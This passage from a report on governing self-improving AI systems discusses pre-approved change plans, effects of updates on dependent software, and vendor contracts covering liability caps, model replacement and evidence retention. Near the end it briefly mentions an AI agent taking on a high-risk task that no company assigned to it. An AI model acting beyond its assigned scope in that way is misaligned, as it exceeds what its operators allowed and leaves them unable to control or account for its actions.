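This method works well for changes with a known form and a measurable result, such as forecast settings and travel times. It works poorly for rewritten dispatch code, because nobody can describe in advance every program a language model might write. The depot could plan tests for such code, but passing them would not justify automatic release in the same way, because an unfamiliar program may fail in situations the tests do not cover. The method is also unsuitable for looser refund rules, because they change what the company owes customers rather than improve how it applies its rules.

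The FDA is also independent of the manufacturer, while the depot would be approving its own plan. Someone outside the team that runs the planner, such as a finance manager who would have to account for the losses, could take the FDA's place but would be less independent.

A plan for one system can also miss effects on others. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates surgical risk and passes its score to programs that advise on anaesthesia and monitor patients afterwards. An update improves the scores for elderly patients and stays within its plan, but the other programs may perform worse because their makers tested them with the old scores. At the depot, a new forecast could similarly disrupt software that plans warehouse shifts from the number of crates ordered, so the tests should cover every program that uses the forecast.

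The EU's exemption for changes determined in advance resembles the FDA's procedure, but it is not yet clear how it will work for medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* calls the scope of the requirements for learning devices unclear, because both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules apply.

### What contracts have to settle

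A customer who loses money because of a vendor's update will usually complain to the company that served them, as Moffatt did. The decision did not address whether Air Canada could recover the money from a software supplier. That depends largely on the contract, and a self-improving system makes it harder to establish who caused the loss. The vendor may have written the learning software, the system may have learned the error from the company's conversations, and a company employee may have approved the update after briefly checking the test results.

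The contract should state whether a client who approves an update accepts its risks. A vendor could argue that approval means acceptance. The client could reply that the vendor's tests had hidden the fault, or that nobody could have judged hundreds of changes in the time available. For updates that go live without approval, the contract has to state whether the client is responsible because it chose the goals.

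A limit on liability may matter more than who was at fault. Suppose the help desk pays its vendor $5,000 a month and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one month's fee. Even if the vendor caused the faulty week that cost $9,000 in extra refunds, the help desk would bear $4,000 of the loss, plus the cost of finding and correcting the affected cases.

The vendor often doesn't control the underlying model either. If the model's supplier replaces it, the help desk's agent may behave differently even though neither the vendor nor the help desk has changed anything. A client can ask for advance notice, time to test the new model and continued access to the old one. Without that access, the client can restore its own instructions and memory but not the old model.

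The two companies also have to agree on who keeps the evidence. To defend itself against a claim, perhaps years later, the help desk needs the conversation, the version number, the company rules in force at the time and the test results. If these records are only on the vendor's servers, the help desk could lose them when it changes vendors. The contract should also specify whether the vendor may use lessons from one client's conversations in another client's agent. Otherwise, a client that ends the contract may take back its data while the vendor keeps what the software learned from that data.

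For high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Article 25 does not specify how they share a loss. Schnurr also finds it unclear who is responsible when an agent takes on a high-risk task that no company assigned to it, and suggests that the authorities may need to give further guidance.
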